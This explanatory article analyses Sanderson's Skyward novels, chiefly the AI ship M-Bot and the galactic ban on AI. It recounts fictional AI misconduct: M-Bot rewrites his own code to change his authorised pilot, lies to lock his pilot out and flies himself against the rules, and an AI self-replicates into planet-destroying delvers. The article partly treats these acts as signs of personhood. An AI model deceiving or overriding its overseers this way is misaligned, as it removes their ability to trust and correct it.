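# M-Bot and the Ban on AI in Brandon Sanderson's Skyward Series

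## What are the Skyward books about, and where do M-Bot and the ban on AI come in?

Skyward is a young adult science fiction series by Brandon Sanderson, an American novelist better known for fantasy. Its four novels are *Skyward* (November 2018), *Starsight* (November 2019), *Cytonic* (November 2021) and *Defiant* (November 2023). Most of the story is narrated by Spensa Nightshade, who is seventeen at the start and wants to be a fighter pilot. She finds an old starship with an artificial intelligence on board, M-Bot, and the two become friends. Readers have a whole novel to get used to M-Bot before they and Spensa learn that the government ruling most of the galaxy forbids AI.

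Delacorte Press publishes the books in the United States as young adult fiction, while foreign publishers sell them to adults. Delacorte had planned to release the third novel, *Cytonic*, in spring 2021, but the pandemic, then paper shortages and printing delays, pushed it back to 23 November. *Preview Cytonic, Book 3 in Brandon Sanderson’s Skyward Series* (2021) gives that date and includes an excerpt.

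### The setting

In *Start Reading Skyward by Brandon Sanderson*, the publisher's sample of the first fifteen chapters, Spensa describes her world as she understands it, but she is wrong about much of it. Her people live on Detritus, a ruined planet surrounded by several layers of ancient space junk, including wrecked stations, metal shields and pieces the size of mountains. Some of the junk still works, such as the huge floating lamps in the lowest layer that light and warm the ground. Other humans built all this and vanished long before Spensa's people arrived, and nobody on Detritus knows who they were.

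Spensa at first believes that her people came to the planet Detritus by accident. About seventy years before the prologue, aliens known as the Krell chased a human fleet there, where it crashed. The survivors went underground and split into small wandering clans, because the Krell could somehow sense crowds and bombed any cavern where too many people gathered. After a handful of pilots beat off a Krell attack in the Battle of Alta, dozens of clans came together around Igneous, a cavern that holds the only machinery on the planet that can build starfighters. They call their nation the Defiant League and their pilots the Defiant Defense Force, or DDF.

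Spensa's father flew in that battle. According to the official history, he lost his nerve and fled, and his own flight shot him down. Spensa has grown up known as the coward's daughter, which is why she is desperate to fly and why the admiral in charge doesn't want her to.

At the end of the first novel Spensa discovers that the Krell are not a species at all. They are a coalition of aliens whose job is to keep humans on Detritus. The second novel fills in the rest: what she knows as the Krell is a government department, and the government is the Superiority, the alliance of alien species that rules most of the galaxy. So the war she grew up in looks, from the other side, like the running of a prison. (By this point the jailers have begun trying to kill the inmates.)

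Faster-than-light travel in these books passes through the nowhere, a dimension outside ordinary space and time. A few people have mental powers, such as teleporting or hearing distant minds, that work through the nowhere. Both the powers and the people who have them are called cytonic. On Detritus, those who know about this inherited ability fear it and call it "the Defect". Early in flight school, the medical staff fit only Spensa's helmet with sensors to record her readings, and her instructor will not tell her why.

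Beings called delvers live in the nowhere, and a delver drawn into ordinary space can destroy a whole planet. Heavy use of cytonic powers can attract one. In an earlier war, humans deliberately summoned delvers and lost control of the consequences, and many planets were destroyed. This history partly explains why the Superiority wants humans locked up. A delver also killed the first inhabitants of Detritus, as Spensa's side learns from old footage at the start of *Starsight*.

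### *Skyward*: Spensa finds M-Bot

The first novel is mostly a flight-school story. Spensa gets into the academy because Cobb, an instructor who was once her father's wingmate, takes her on against the admiral's wishes. In response, the admiral bars her from the dormitories and the mess hall. She lives on rats and mushrooms and sleeps in a cave outside the base, where she has found a wrecked ship of unfamiliar design.

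For fifteen chapters, the ship is only a machine that Spensa is trying to repair. She trades rat meat for the chance to scavenge a power source from an old water heater, but it supplies only enough current to make a diagnostic panel flicker and something in the cockpit hum. Then a fellow cadet, Jorgen, tells the whole class who her father was. That night she goes to the shed where he keeps an expensive hovercar and removes its power unit, partly for the ship and partly out of spite. When she installs it, the ship wakes up and introduces itself.

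This is M-Bot (full designation MB-1021), an AI whose memory banks are corrupted. It knows that its pilot, Commander Spears, left it in the cave, but it remembers little of what came before. It still follows its orders to lie low and not reveal itself, though it can no longer recall their purpose.

M-Bot is also far beyond anything the humans of Detritus can make. When Spensa was seven, a two-way radio was a marvel that only pilots were allowed to carry. She and her friend Rodge, who has left the academy to become an engineer, secretly repair the ship with salvaged parts, including the booster from a dead classmate's fighter. During the final battle, Spensa crashes a borrowed, damaged fighter while trying to stop a bomber headed for her people. Cobb flies M-Bot out to her, and she uses the ship to destroy the bomber. She and M-Bot then fly up through the debris into space, where her cytonic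 sense lets her overhear the Krell and learn what they really are.

That ends the secrecy, at least at home, and by *Starsight* M-Bot is part of the war effort. The book's third chapter, which Paste printed as *A Pilot and Her Flightleader Face Off in This Exclusive Excerpt* (2019), begins with M-Bot working out the approach as Spensa returns to base from a battle.

### *Starsight*: the ban

Readers learn of the Superiority's ban on AI in the second novel, *Starsight*. The ban would have been hard to introduce earlier, because this is the first book in which Spensa leaves her own people and lives among the Superiority's citizens.

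Spensa goes to Starsight, a Superiority space station, as a spy. The DDF is holding its own, but the Superiority keeps sending more warships, and without a hyperdrive the humans can neither escape nor strike back. When an alien cytonic named Alanik crash-lands on Detritus on her way to try out as a Superiority pilot, Spensa takes her place. M-Bot disguises Spensa with a hologram, and she teleports to the station with M-Bot and her pet slug, Doomslug. The order to hide had mainly been a nuisance to Spensa on Detritus, but on Starsight she has a practical reason to keep M-Bot hidden, because AI is illegal there. The official worry is that AI attracts delvers, which the Superiority is training her new flight to fight.

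Spensa uses a small drone that she and M-Bot build to find out how the Superiority travels so safely. Each ship's hyperdrive is a live hyperslug, a cytonic slug of the same kind as Doomslug, and the Superiority keeps this secret. Sanderson planted a clue in the first book, where Doomslug can move very fast but never seems to do it while Spensa is looking.

Cuna, a minister, wants peace with the humans. Cuna's rival Winzik, who runs the department Spensa knows as the Krell, wants power and is willing to summon a delver and blame humans for it. Brade, Winzik's human cytonic, summons the delver. In desperation, Spensa diverts it from Detritus to Starsight, then regrets this, follows the delver there and manages to send it back to the nowhere. An official of the government whose law rests on fear of delvers thus had one summoned, which matters when judging that law.

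Spensa has to abandon M-Bot's ship when Brade exposes her, and Winzik's people take it apart. M-Bot escapes by moving into the little drone. When Winzik seizes power, Spensa flees into the nowhere with the drone and Doomslug.

### *Cytonic* and *Defiant*

*Cytonic* takes place almost entirely inside the nowhere. Its outer region contains drifting pieces of land and pirate gangs, and at its centre is a bright area called the lightburst, where the delvers are. People who stay in the nowhere too long lose their memories. Spensa travels with M-Bot and an explorer who goes by Chet Starfinder and at first seems to be M-Bot's lost pilot, Spears. Chet is actually the delver from Starsight, changed by having met Spensa. She views a series of recorded memories, the last of which reveals that the delvers began as an artificial intelligence. Meanwhile, Winzik and Brade make a deal with the delvers, who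 will support the Superiority's rule if it kills all the cytonics. M-Bot turns to face the delvers so that Spensa can escape, and appears to be destroyed. Chet merges with Spensa, and she returns home with a delver's memories.

*Defiant* covers the end of the war. In the publisher's synopsis of the paperback, Spensa has returned from the nowhere changed by it, her old flight is holding off Winzik and gathering allies, and the open question is how much of herself she would give up to win (Penguin Random House, 2024). The humans and their allies do win, as the sequel opens after the Superiority's defeat.

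### Other stories in the same universe

Sanderson's fans and publishers call the whole setting the Cytoverse. It starts with "Defending Elysium", a short story published before the novels and set hundreds of years earlier. Winter Is Coming's *Everything to know about Blightfall, the new Skyward book* (2026) treats the story as optional background on how the setting's technology came about. It is more relevant to readers interested in the delvers, because *Cytonic* traces their history back to Jason Write, the first human to discover he was cytonic.

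Three novellas, known together as *Skyward Flight*, follow the people Spensa leaves behind on Detritus while she is in the nowhere. *Sunreach* centres on the pilot FM, *ReDawn* on Alanik and *Evershore* on Jorgen. Penguin Random House's *Delacorte Press and Listening Library to Publish Brandon Sanderson’s Skyward Flight Novellas* gives planned release dates of 28 September, 26 October and 28 December 2021, on either side of *Cytonic*'s release. Sanderson and Janci Patterson share the credit, but according to Winter Is Coming, Patterson did most of the writing, and Sanderson edited and advised.

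Patterson also co-wrote *Blightfall*, which came out on 1 September 2026 and opens a trilogy named Riftwake. In the book, the war is over, and the DDF now sends diplomats to human settlements that the long conflict had cut off. According to Common Sense Media's review, the narration alternates between Arturo Mendez, one of Spensa's classmates, who has just taken over the flight and worries about what a fighter pilot is for in peacetime, and Sadie Chay, a less experienced pilot who wants to prove herself. A supposedly routine escort mission to the planet Blightfall goes wrong. In *State of the Sanderson 2025*, Sanderson (2025) wrote that he had already read the trilogy's second book and had an outline of the third.

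### The television adaptation

No Skyward television series has been released yet. Universal Television bought the rights in 2020 but made nothing with them. In that same December 2025 update, Sanderson placed a new attempt at step four on his ten-step scale for screen projects. He was writing a pilot with showrunners but still needed a network or streaming service to buy it.

The public announcement followed in May 2026. Reactor's *Brandon Sanderson’s Sci-Fi Novel Skyward Being Adapted Into a TV Series* (2026), citing the trade paper Deadline, named the producer as Tomorrow Studios, which made Netflix's live-action *One Piece*, and the showrunners as Jed Whedon and Maurissa Tancharoen of *Agents of S.H.I.E.L.D.* "We haven't picked a streamer yet," Sanderson said in a video quoted in Winter Is Coming's *Brandon Sanderson reveals the one big thing missing*.

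The most recent news is from October, when *科幻影集《Skyward》試播集開發有譜 布蘭登·山德森曝新進度* (方, 2026), a Chinese-language digest of foreign press coverage, reported that the showrunners had returned to work after about three months away for family reasons, with a new proposal for the pilot. Sanderson's role seems to have shrunk since May, from co-writing the script to writing one scene.

Gizmodo's *Brandon Sanderson’s ‘Skyward’ TV Series Adaptation in the Works* guesses that the show will cover only the first novel. If so, viewers would see M-Bot wake up in the cave, but the law against AI would not appear until a later season.

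## Does M-Bot become a person, and how do the books show it?

By the end of the series, M-Bot is a person in the sense that matters most, because his interests and choices count for their own sake and his friends act accordingly. (Spensa's narration calls him "he".) In the first novel he denies being alive, and through much of the second he keeps asking whether he is. Being alive isn't enough to make something a person, since even a slug is alive. But M-Bot seems to be worried about personhood, about whether there is anyone in the ship who can be hurt or wronged.

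### *Skyward*: the dead pilot's orders

M-Bot talks like a person, but he tells Spensa that his personality is a program that makes him easier for humans to work with. Some of his behaviour fits this explanation, since a program meant to put pilots at ease would probably be polite and harmless. In a Reactor piece about lovable AI characters, Deana Whitney recalled that he likes telling people they have nice shoes and never accepts "Massacre-Bot", the nickname Spensa tries out on him.

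M-Bot's interest in mushrooms fits less well, because cataloguing fungus doesn't make a ship easier to work with. The novel attributes the interest to damaged software, which turned Commander Spears's order to lie low and "take stock" into a survey of the local mushrooms. The fan post *The importance of mushrooms* doubts this explanation and speculates that M-Bot is rationalising a habit whose real motive he lost along with his memory. Either way, he has an enthusiasm he can't properly explain, which makes him seem more like a person than the remarks about shoes do.

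In chapter 22 he also worries about lying, which he has just discovered, because he can only act sensibly on accurate data and people may be giving him false data. Spensa answers that everyone lives with that risk. SuperSummary's *Important Quotes*, part of a study guide to the novel, treats this as an existential concern for a being made of logic and data. A navigation system with unreliable sensors would have the same engineering problem, although it wouldn't raise it.

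M-Bot's order to hide conflicts with Spensa's need for a ship that will fight. When Rodge gets M-Bot into the air for a test flight, without boosters or working weapons, Spensa flies the ship higher than DDF pilots go and tries to persuade M-Bot that he can fight. SuperSummary's *Part 4 Summary* recounts that he refuses, citing his last pilot. Around the same time, he admits to being afraid. With Spears gone he has no purpose, so he holds on to the last one Spears gave him. When Spensa tells him to become someone new, he asks if she has any idea how hard that is.

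Six chapters later M-Bot is no closer to an answer. "I am broken, and do not know how to fulfill my purpose," he tells Spensa. In chapter 43 he gives up on compromise. He reasons that if Spensa keeps flying him, she will not be able to avoid battle, because "it is your nature". Then he shuts himself down. Oddly, the machine treats the girl as the one who can't depart from her programming. Spensa, who has lost several friends by now, experiences the shutdown as another death.

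M-Bot comes back in the final battle, when Cobb flies him out to Spensa. According to SuperSummary, M-Bot explains that he never shut down completely and could hear her calling for help, so he rewrote some of his code to make her his pilot in place of his long-dead one.

M-Bot uses a loophole. He still obeys his pilot, but he changes who the pilot is. He also still needs somebody to fly him, so Cobb has to come along. But he has known for many chapters that Spears is gone, and he makes the change only when Spensa is in danger and calling for him.

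### *Starsight*: what M-Bot may not do

The second novel's opening chapters, available online as Sanderson's *Sneak Peek*, describe M-Bot's limits more clearly. Galactic law forbids a ship to pilot itself, and Spensa notes that even M-Bot is "severely limited" in what he can do on his own. M-Bot also says that his programming makes him incapable of lying.

M-Bot's rule about lying is narrow. He can threaten that his robot ghost will haunt Spensa if she gets them both killed, then tell her moments later that ghosts aren't real. On the Starsight station, he can cover her face with a hologram while she spies. At her request, he keeps Jorgen and Cobb off the radio when they want to shout at her. But he can't reliably keep quiet. When Cobb brings up her latest stunt, M-Bot cheerfully starts telling him what she had in mind, and she hits the mute button on the bracelet that carries M-Bot's voice.

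Much of M-Bot's humour in these chapters comes from his attempts to imitate human behaviour. He finds sighs and glances too easy to misread, so he says "Resigned sigh" and "Dismissive eye-roll" aloud. When Spensa jokes about wanting eye black, the paint that athletes wore on Old Earth, he projects it onto her face before Jorgen tells her off. She tells M-Bot that someone should rewrite his humour program. The ground crew assume that he has moods.

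M-Bot has firm views on which machines are like him. The automatic guns around Detritus have only simple targeting functions, not true AI, and he compares being jealous of them to Spensa being jealous of a rat. In a passage collected in Goodreads' *Starsight Quotes*, he hacks another ship's computer and is disappointed not to find a second AI that could complain about organic beings with him. The joke also makes him seem slightly lonely.

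When Brade's betrayal forces Spensa to leave M-Bot behind, he escapes into the little spy drone. He has no pilot there to save or obey, and this time he acts to save himself.

The drone cannot run M-Bot's mind at its old speed, and when Spensa finds him after the move, his speech is slow and slurred, as if he were on strong painkillers. But he can now fly where he likes. Whitney and Vest (2021), in *Full Spoiler Review*, thought that this gave him an autonomy he never had in his ship, and that he could not have grown in the same way without losing the ship. Both had read the third novel in draft as members of Sanderson's team of test readers. Whitney was less convinced that M-Bot had needed to lose speed as well, since he recovers it almost as soon as the next book begins.

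### *Cytonic*: anger, and a lie

M-Bot uses his new freedom almost immediately to storm off. He and Spensa have just fallen out of a stone wall into a jungle in the nowhere, and she is proposing a base camp when he says he is angry. She agrees, thinking he means at Brade, but he is angry at her.

M-Bot starts with his old disclaimer that what he feels isn't real anger, just a synthetic version his processors create to give humans a realistic approximation. He can't finish the explanation and instead says, "I don't care anymore if the emotions are fake." He then complains, in the scene printed in full in *Preview Cytonic, Book 3 in Brandon Sanderson’s Skyward Series*, that Spensa abandoned him, that strangers tore up his body, and that she dragged him into the nowhere against his will. He asks why he keeps letting her push him into things.

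Spensa handles this badly. She asks whether they can talk about it later, recalling the first page of *Starsight*, where M-Bot teases her that humans say "later" to mean a time more convenient to them. She tells him that they are soldiers and soldiers make hard decisions. He shouts back that *she* is a soldier, and he is a survey AI designed to search for mushrooms. In the first book, his mushroom search came from a misread order, but now he defines himself by it. His shouting makes something roar in the distance, and he flies away sobbing. Spensa reflects that he was designed to be the emotionally stable one.

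M-Bot is not very good at having feelings yet. He picks terrible moments for heart-to-heart talks. He reports that he is "not enthused by my first experiments in self-determination", having spent so much of the time since his awakening lost, pouting or being chased by monsters. He grows fond of cacti. A reader's review on The StoryGraph quotes an exchange in which he finds that it feels good to at least pretend to be in control, and asks Spensa if this is how she feels all the time. He eventually forgives her but stays angry for a while afterward, which Whitney singled out as a sign of how complicated his emotions had become.

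M-Bot's sacrifice comes near the lightburst, Spensa's way home. This account follows Coppermind, a fan-run encyclopedia of Sanderson's fiction. Chet, the former delver, has already left the ship to draw the delvers off, and they have caught him. Ten thousand more ships appear and form a wall across the path. Spensa lands, and Doomslug disguises their ship as a rock. M-Bot then tells Spensa that two hyperslugs are outside. She goes out with Doomslug and Hesho, a small foxlike alien from her old flight on Starsight, and M-Bot locks the ship behind them.

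M-Bot lies when he says there are hyperslugs outside, though he once said his programming made lying impossible. He also takes off alone, piloting himself. The delvers, believing that Spensa is on board, chase and destroy him, and she walks into the lightburst.

The scene works largely because M-Bot lies. If he had asked, Spensa might well have refused, and she promises through the locked door to come back for him somehow. She left him behind at the end of *Starsight* because she thought she had to, but this time he makes the decision for her.

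### *Defiant*: M-Bot without a machine

At the start of the fourth novel, M-Bot survives as a consciousness without a body. Spensa searches the nowhere for him without success, but he later contacts her telepathically. According to SuperSummary's *Plot Summary*, he has been hiding among the delvers, where he is well placed to help. When Brade captures Spensa, M-Bot gets word to Jorgen, and the planet Detritus jumps across space to the enemy's system.

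In his best scene in the book, M-Bot, who was once alarmed to learn that people lie, impersonates a delver. The delvers constantly blend their minds to check that they are all the same. M-Bot joins in and uses the blending to spread doubt about Brade, which stalls the delvers while Spensa is in trouble elsewhere.

M-Bot also tells Spensa how to beat the delvers. Because she now belongs to both ordinary space and the timeless nowhere, she can force time into the nowhere and strip away the protection that keeps the delvers' old grief buried. She could leave them in agony forever, but she chooses to help them heal. For the last fight, M-Bot makes himself a new ship. Spensa and Hesho had been building him one by hand, but he forms this one directly in ordinary space, as delvers do with their bodies. Spensa flies it against Brade and wins. Afterwards, M-Bot joins the crew she takes to explore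 unmapped planets.

### Where do the feelings come from?

During a dogfight at the start of *Starsight*, M-Bot says he probably likes humans only because someone programmed him to. He sees no difference between that and the instinct that programs a mother bird to love her ugly, featherless chicks.

This is quite a good reply to the objection that a feeling must be fake if something installed it. By that reasoning, the bird's love would be fake too, and presumably so would Spensa's for her friends. But the comparison shows only that programmed affection could be real, and leaves open whether M-Bot's is. Evolution favored birds that actually looked after their chicks, whereas M-Bot says in *Skyward* that his makers needed him to be pleasant company, and seeming fond of people might be enough for that.

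As M-Bot enters the nowhere at the end of *Starsight*, he notices that his thoughts are speeding up, and by the first chapter of *Cytonic* he is talking quickly and clearly again. The nowhere seems to give him back the speed he lost in the drone, since he had thought quickly for two novels inside his ship. It doesn't seem to be the source of his emotions, even though his outburst follows almost at once, because he was already admitting to fear in the first novel. His anger has an ordinary cause, which is that his best friend left him with people who took him to pieces.

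Like M-Bot, the delvers began as an AI, and they have spent their existence suppressing grief for humans they loved. In both cases, the machine's feelings become impossible to ignore when it loses someone. That suggests attachment matters more than processing speed, although it doesn't explain how a program becomes attached to anyone.

### How good is the evidence?

M-Bot's own statements are the weakest evidence, partly because he says both that he is alive and that he isn't. Makers who could program a personality could also program it to say either. The rule against lying would make M-Bot sincere, but he could still be wrong about himself, and his account of himself changes. By the time he is surest that his feelings matter, he is also well on the way to being able to lie.

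M-Bot's emotional displays are slightly better evidence that he is a person, although a clever imitation could also sob and sulk. He said his personality existed to make him easier to work with, but in the jungle it makes him nearly impossible to work with. He abandons his only ally in a dangerous place after making enough noise to attract whatever lives there. The scene counts against his original explanation, but it doesn't rule out a malfunction, since he was damaged long before anyone put him in a drone.

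Choosing against orders might be evidence that M-Bot is a person. When he refuses to fight in *Skyward*, he is obeying someone else, though Spensa sees it as independence. His real choice is to rewrite his code to make her his pilot. A sceptic could describe even that as maintenance, since the pilot on record is dead, a living candidate is calling, and the system updates the record. An imitation with two conflicting goals and access to its own code might do the same. His escape into the drone and his lie at the lightburst are harder to describe this way, because no pilot asked for either and the lie works against what his pilot would have wanted.

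Self-sacrifice proves very little on its own. The Krell's drones fly to their destruction all the time, and a decoy flare does what M-Bot does at the end of *Cytonic*. M-Bot's sacrifice is stronger evidence because he has spent the book showing what he has to lose. He mourned his first body and was furious that Spensa left him to die. He has visibly wanted to keep his life, and he understands what is about to happen when he gives it up. A sufficiently good imitation could still produce the whole sequence, including the grievance, but it would have to imitate a person's entire history. It's then hard to say what the sceptic thinks is missing, apart from the feeling itself, which nobody can observe from outside in humans either.

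In a short exchange on roughly this point in *Starsight*, one speaker objects that feelings are "the opposite of proof", and the other answers, "Not when the thing you're trying to prove is someone's humanity." This is a poor test if it means that a reader's or a friend's feelings can prove M-Bot is a person. Whitney wrote after the first two books that M-Bot may exist only as program code, yet he "brings forth all my human emotions". That describes Whitney's reaction but doesn't establish that M-Bot is a person, since plenty of people have cried over characters who don't exist at all.

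In *Defiant*, Sanderson more or less settles the question by fiat. M-Bot can now think and speak without any processors, so nobody can say that he is merely a program running on a machine. In the earlier jungle scene, just after M-Bot flies off, Spensa reaches out with her cytonic sense and touches two minds nearby. One is familiar and contented (probably Doomslug, whom she is unknowingly carrying in her pocket), and the other is a stranger who answers her. She doesn't notice M-Bot, miserable in his drone, perhaps because she can only sense other cytonics. By the fourth book, his voice reaches her mind directly, which it didn't do before. The change shows that he has a mind of the same general sort as the delvers', but it doesn't make the earlier scenes any stronger as evidence.

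Spensa's affection for M-Bot is a different kind of problem, because readers learn nearly everything about him through her. When she writes that he sobbed, she is interpreting a noise from a speaker. She does misread others. On Starsight she realises that she has badly misjudged the minister Cuna, largely because of facial expressions that mean something else in Cuna's species. But in that case she was too suspicious, and she isn't consistently generous to M-Bot either. She mutes him, calls him a robot and leaves him behind when the war requires it. In the jungle she would much rather he help her find a cave than talk about his feelings.

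## Why does the Superiority ban AI, and does the story prove it right?

The Superiority bans AI on the grounds that it attracts delvers. The delvers are themselves many thousands of copies of an AI, so the people who feared AI had more reason to than they knew. The ban is still hard to defend. In both delver attacks on inhabited places shown in the novels, something other than AI brings the delver. The threat ends only when Spensa and the hyperslugs help the delvers with their grief.

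### What the ban covers

The Superiority bans machines that think for themselves, as M-Bot does. Simpler machines are legal, including cleaning drones and the many Krell fighters that pilots fly by remote control.

The series is less clear about how the Superiority enforces the ban. Winzik's people take M-Bot's ship apart after Brade exposes Spensa, and that may be how they usually treat an illegal AI. But the ship also belonged to an enemy spy and carried better technology than the Superiority's own, so they had good reason to dismantle it even if they never noticed M-Bot.

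The story also gives little explanation for the ban. On a fan forum, ILuvHats (2019) called it "the odd rule" compared with the limits on cytonic powers and wireless communication. Someone who replied estimated that the story had so far included about a dozen warnings about AI, and said that nobody alive was able or willing to give the reasons for them.

Humans, the Superiority's enemies, were also wary of AI. They built M-Bot but prevented him from flying the ship or firing its weapons. According to a fan-written character guide on TV Tropes, he shuts down and restarts if he even thinks about how to get around these limits. So the Superiority probably didn't invent the fear of AI.

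### Does AI attract delvers?

Heavy use of cytonic powers draws delvers because they experience it as a painful buzzing. Once in ordinary space, they try to crush whatever is making the noise, according to the TV Tropes page on *Starsight*.

In this universe, a computer can think fast enough to be a true AI only if it has cytonic circuitry, so M-Bot uses the nowhere whenever he thinks. This answers a question Necessary Eagle asked in *Unanswered questions at the end of Starsight (spoilers duh)*: "There's nothing cytonic about robots... is there?" One person guessed in reply that M-Bot sends millions of faster-than-light signals a second. If that's roughly right, an AI would be a source of constant noise to the delvers, and the official reason for the ban makes sense.

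The events of the books give the ban little support, though. M-Bot is awake for months on Detritus and then on Starsight, and no delver appears until Brade works hard to summon one. But M-Bot is only one AI, and a galaxy full of them might be much louder.

The older attack, on the first inhabitants of Detritus, also has an explanation other than AI. In the chapter printed in Den of Geek's *Brandon Sanderson’s Starsight*, Spensa watches a recording that a man made on one of the planet's defence platforms as the delver arrived. Without mentioning AI, he reports that the "cytoshields" meant to protect the planet have failed and says, "The delver has heard our communications, and followed them to us."

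Before *Cytonic* came out, readers had reason to suspect that the ban was propaganda. The Superiority rules mainly through its monopoly on safe faster-than-light travel, since it can cut off any planet that rebels. To protect the secret of how this travel works, it spreads the story that hyperslugs are dangerously venomous, and people usually kill them on sight. A reader in ILuvHats's thread thought the warnings about AI might be a similar lie.

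The Superiority had also banned other technology before. Spensa's flightmate Vapor is a figment, one of a species of living clouds that once allied with humans. *M-Bot and Figments. Is he one?* (Lightspine, 2019) quotes the passage in which Vapor examines the spy drone and recognises its security devices as her own people's work, "the kind that was forbidden us after the war". The wish to disarm a former enemy could explain that ban without any fear of delvers. The Superiority might similarly have banned AI partly because human warships had it.

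### Where the delvers came from

ILuvHats proposed a different theory a week after *Starsight* was published. He suggested that humans had built the delvers as AIs, that the delvers had forgotten the creatures around them were intelligent, and that they had multiplied because they were lonely.

He gave up the theory the same day, after reading a remark Sanderson made at the book's release party on 26 November 2019. A fan had asked whether the delvers came into existence after the time of Jason Write, the hero of "Defending Elysium". "They existed, but Jason didn't know about them," Sanderson answered, adding that he had basically put them into this universe when he was writing *Skyward*. ILuvHats concluded that humans couldn't have made the delvers, which already existed when humans were only starting to explore space.

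In *Cytonic*, Spensa learns the history behind the ban from memories recorded in the portals of the nowhere. After his wife, Lanna, died, Jason built an AI from her memories and personality, according to The Coppermind's *Jason Write*. He had found out that AIs could develop emotions in the nowhere, so he took this one there, hoping it would become a real mind.

It worked, but Jason died days after she began to feel emotions. She had loved him and other humans, and she didn't know how to live with losing them. She went back into the nowhere, where time doesn't pass, and rewrote herself to seal off the memories. She also copied herself many thousands of times so that she would never be alone again, and those copies are the delvers.

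The delvers hate everything that comes from ordinary space because things change there, and change reminds them that they could be hurt again. They distrust even each other's experiences. According to TV Tropes, when a delver returns from a trip outside, the others erase its memory of the trip. Their effort to forget also affects everyone else in the nowhere, which is why visitors lose their own memories.

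In *Starsight*, the delvers seem merely ignorant. They mistake people for noisy insects, and the delver that later becomes Chet leaves in horror when Spensa shows him that the insects are people. The other delvers decide that her contact with him was a deliberate attack by malicious invaders, and after that the same appeal doesn't work on them.

Sanderson's remark is hard to reconcile with all this, because in *Cytonic* the delvers come into being after Jason's death. Perhaps beings outside time have, in some sense, always existed. Sanderson may also have been protecting a twist or not yet have settled on their origin. He clearly didn't have delvers in mind when he wrote "Defending Elysium", so he had to add them to Jason's story later.

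### The case for the ban

The delvers' history gives supporters of the ban a better argument than the official one. A single AI created the worst danger in the galaxy, and the man who built her was a widower who missed his wife. Grieving humans can also do terrible things, but they can't make thousands of copies of their grief that last forever.

Chet explains in *Cytonic* that an AI usually develops free will and emotions after a few weeks or years in the nowhere. At that stage, it has about the emotional maturity of a toddler. If the galaxy allowed large numbers of AIs, sooner or later another one would face a loss it couldn't handle, and whole planets might suffer.

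M-Bot could plausibly have become a delver. After *Starsight*, a reader in ILuvHats's thread predicted that he would become a major antagonist because he was confused, his friendship with Spensa was damaged, and he had gone past the limits his makers thought safe. When *Cytonic* begins, he is in the nowhere with strong new emotions and a fresh loss, much as Jason's AI was. He later manages to pass for a delver.

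### The case against it

But M-Bot doesn't become a delver, and the most obvious reason is that he isn't alone. Spensa is still there after he shouts at her, whereas the one person Jason's AI depended on was dead. On this view, grief and isolation caused the danger, and the Superiority is punishing harmless minds without addressing either.

The ban may even make the isolation worse, because an AI that already exists has to hide. M-Bot spends most of *Starsight* stuck in his ship while Spensa is out spying. In *Full Spoiler Discussion of Brandon Sanderson's Starsight* (Cole and Whitney, 2019), Cole suspects that this contributed to his worries about his own mortality, since a mind that thinks so quickly has a lot of time to brood.

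The two AIs differed in experience as well as company. M-Bot had spent months with Spensa before he entered the nowhere, and Chet suspects that M-Bot was already a real mind, or nearly one, held back by his programming. So he may have coped better simply because he had more practice. That would be an argument for bringing AIs up slowly and carefully, which the ban makes illegal.

The ban also doesn't get rid of the delvers that already exist. At best, it prevents new ones and perhaps keeps the existing ones from noticing anybody.

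### How *Defiant* tests the two readings

In the last book, Spensa helps the delvers when she could have left them in agony. She had felt kinship with them, though it terrified her, since the first chapter of *Cytonic*, printed in *Preview Cytonic, Book 3 in Brandon Sanderson’s Skyward Series*.

According to SuperSummary's *Defiant*, Spensa separates from Chet and shows the delvers that he has healed by living with his pain. The Superiority's captive hyperslugs then comfort the delvers, who begin to recover. When Brade orders the slugs killed, the furious delvers send drones across the galaxy to rescue them all and bring them to Detritus.

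Comforting the delvers helps, even though they are still AIs at the end of the book and there are as many of them as before. This is strong evidence that being AIs wasn't what made them want to destroy planets.

Spensa's solution is weaker evidence that the ban was always a mistake, because nobody could have tried it earlier. It needed a human who had merged with a delver, an AI who had been hiding among them, and thousands of slugs willing to comfort strangers while suffering themselves. Until then, keeping quiet was about the best anyone could do. The recovered delvers are also still dangerous, since they have just shown that they can reach every part of the galaxy when they are angry.

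The delvers and the slugs negotiate a peace treaty that limits hyperjumps, the instant faster-than-light journeys through the nowhere, to reduce the noise they make. The official reason for the ban therefore contained some truth, but the treaty restricts the noise without outlawing anyone who makes it.

### Winzik, Brade and the delvers

The Superiority's leaders don't act as if delvers are what they fear most. They routinely send living minds into the nowhere, where the delvers live. They use portals at five stations to mine the acclivity stone their ships fly on, and they exile criminals and dissidents to the nowhere.

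Even the flight that trains to fight delvers is partly a front. Cuna and Winzik set it up together, but Cuna hoped to show the value of the species that the Superiority calls "lesser" and to collect evidence of Winzik's crimes, while Winzik used it to prepare his coup. Winzik knew the secret of safe travel was about to come out. Without its monopoly, the Superiority would need another way to frighten people, and he planned to use a delver under his control. He has Brade summon one but loses control of it almost at once.

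This doesn't deter Winzik. In *Cytonic* he and Brade make a pact with the delvers, and in *Defiant* he shows them the captured Spensa as proof that he is silencing cytonics as agreed. A government that bans AI is now allied with thousands of copies of the most destructive AI in history. Winzik probably doesn't know that the delvers are AIs, since Spensa learns it only from a memory they were trying to keep her from reaching.

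Brade then shoots Winzik and reveals that she has been running the military all along. She continues the war even though she is cytonic and the pact, taken literally, would require her death.

The claim that AI attracts delvers could still be true, because people can be right about a danger and still exploit it. But banning AI did little to protect anyone from officials willing to summon a delver themselves.

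### Humans and hyperslugs

The Superiority confines or uses other minds besides AIs. It sorts species into primary and secondary intelligence, and TV Tropes notes that "intelligence" in practice means usefulness to the Superiority. Humans rank near the bottom, and the government keeps them in twelve preserves besides Detritus. In *Starsight*, an expert on a news programme says that the humans of Detritus are no more than insects and that killing them is nothing to regret, and the delvers wrongly think the same of everyone.

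A few humans live outside the preserves under licence. Officials took Brade from her family when she was seven and raised her to think that all humans are monsters. Whitney and Vest mention that Maksim, one of the pirates Spensa meets in the nowhere, had owners who kept him as a pet. In an earlier discussion with Cole, Whitney suggested that readers can compare the treatment of humans with M-Bot's questions about himself.

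The Superiority has a better reason to fear humans than to fear M-Bot, because humans used delvers as a weapon. But it imprisons the people on Detritus even though they were born generations later and most of them have never heard of a delver.

The hyperslugs are the closest comparison to AI, since their minds also work partly through the nowhere. The Superiority finds them useful, so it boxes them and installs them in ships. At first this looked fairly benign. TV Tropes' page on *Starsight* said the slugs didn't appear to suffer, although a commenter under Cole and Whitney's review was uneasy because Spensa could hear them screaming.

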